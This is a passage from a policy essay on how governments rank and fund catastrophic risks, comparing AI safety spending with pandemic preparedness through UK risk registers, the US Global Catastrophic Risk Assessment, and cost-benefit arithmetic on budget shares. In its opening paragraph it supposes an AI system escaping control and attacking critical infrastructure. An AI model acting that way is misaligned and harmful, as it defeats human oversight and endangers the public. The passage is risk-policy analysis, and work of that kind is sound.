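AI is not on the grid. The UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, one that does harm gradually over years, and covers it with 25 others in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that such scenarios were in another register, which the science department keeps (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some effects of AI are gradual, but an AI system that escaped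 control and attacked critical infrastructure would be a sudden emergency. Keeping that risk in another register makes it harder to compare with a pandemic.

### The American assessment

The United States has tried to compare global catastrophes specifically. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have the risks assessed. RAND carried out the assessment, and the Department of Homeland Security published it in late October 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards but not solar storms.

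| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations |
| Supervolcano | Once in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on global effects |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Warming above 4°C | Under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
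| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues sorted hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. They considered harm to ecosystems, institutions and human wellbeing as well as deaths. They did not focus on probabilities, because the evidence for many of them is thin. They recommend writing plans for the hazards with enough evidence and funding research on the rest.

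For AI this mostly means research and oversight. They list no measures for responding to an AI catastrophe or recovering from one, because they think its course is too uncertain. They also warn that low confidence in an estimate does not imply a low probability. A government that waited for good evidence before paying for protection could therefore neglect a threat where the next dollar would do the most good.

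The act also calls for a strategy to keep civilians safe in a catastrophe and a national exercise to test it. In March 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14239 went further towards dividing money by requiring a national register that would quantify risks to infrastructure and inform federal budget priorities.

### AI or pandemics

The next dollar should go to reducing AI risk only if it would prevent a larger expected loss than it would in the best remaining pandemic programme. The vaccine factories that Glennerster and colleagues proposed provide a benchmark. Going from half the planned capacity to all of it costs $30 billion up front and adds $201 billion in net benefits, or about $6.70 per up-front dollar.

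To do as well, $10 billion for AI safety would have to produce a net benefit of $67 billion, or $77 billion before subtracting its cost. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, and value each life at $1.3 million, as Glennerster and colleagues did. The loss is then $6.5 quadrillion, and without discounting the $10 billion has to lower the chance of the catastrophe by

$77 billion ÷ $6.5 quadrillion = about 1 in 84,000

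If AI has about a 0.05% chance per decade of causing extinction, as the superforecasters estimate, the money must remove 2.4% of that risk. If the chance is 0.4%, as the AI experts estimate, removing 0.3% of the risk is enough.

These shares look small, but the return on factories comes from a detailed model of vaccine production, and nobody has a comparable model of what $10 billion would do for AI safety.

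Current spending on reducing AI risk is small, which is a reason to give it more of the budget, since the first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve the most. This reasoning holds only if good projects lack money. If experienced researchers are scarce, extra funding may mostly raise their salaries.

### When one measure protects against two threats

The risks from AI and pandemics partly overlap, because AI could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. Willis and colleagues list the worsening of existing risks, including pandemics, among the most significant consequences of AI. Vaccine factories, early detection and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could protect people whether or not AI contributed to the outbreak.

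Martin and Pindyck treat a measure that reduces several risks as a single project with combined benefits and one cost. Suppose a detection system costs $5 billion a year and prevents annual expected losses of $4 billion from natural pandemics and $2 billion from pathogens designed with AI. A health ministry that counts only natural outbreaks would reject it, and so would an AI agency that counts only AI-designed pathogens. Together they should fund it, because it prevents $6 billion in expected losses a year.

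Once a disease surveillance system exists, other measures against AI-designed pathogens would prevent fewer additional deaths. The next dollar spent on AI risk might then do more good in research on loss of control, because disease surveillance does nothing to reduce most of that risk.

### A fixed share for each threat

All this assumes that somebody can estimate what the next dollar achieves. When the estimates are too poor to compare, a government could give each threat a fixed share of the budget. The argument for fixed shares depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a government has $10 billion to divide between two threats, one of which is ten times as important as the other, and nobody knows which. Suppose also that the benefit grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good.

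| Plan | Benefit if the guess is right | Benefit if the guess is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on one threat | 31.6 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| Half on each | 24.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 |

Dividing the money evenly gives a higher average and avoids the worst result. If each additional dollar spent on a threat did as much good as the last, the averages would be the same and an even split would only reduce the variation. A government that knew which threat was more important could get 31.8 units of benefit, so research that settled this would be worth up to 7.2 units.

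Fixed shares would also protect programmes from the surges and cuts seen in pandemic funding. A laboratory with a guaranteed budget can keep its staff even after ten years without an outbreak.

One weakness of fixed shares is that they depend on how officials list the threats. If natural and engineered pandemics count as two threats, disease gets twice as much money as it would if they counted as one. Equal shares also waste money on threats that nobody knows how to reduce. Willis and colleagues, for example, know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption. Dividing the $4 billion equally among the three invented hazards at the start would prevent about $7.9 billion in losses, roughly 90% as much as the best plan, but some of the money for hazard C would achieve very little.

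A compromise is to guarantee enough money to pay a small expert staff for each threat and study what protection would cost, and let programmes compete for the rest of the budget. Officials could then move money towards or away from AI as they learned what the first projects had achieved.
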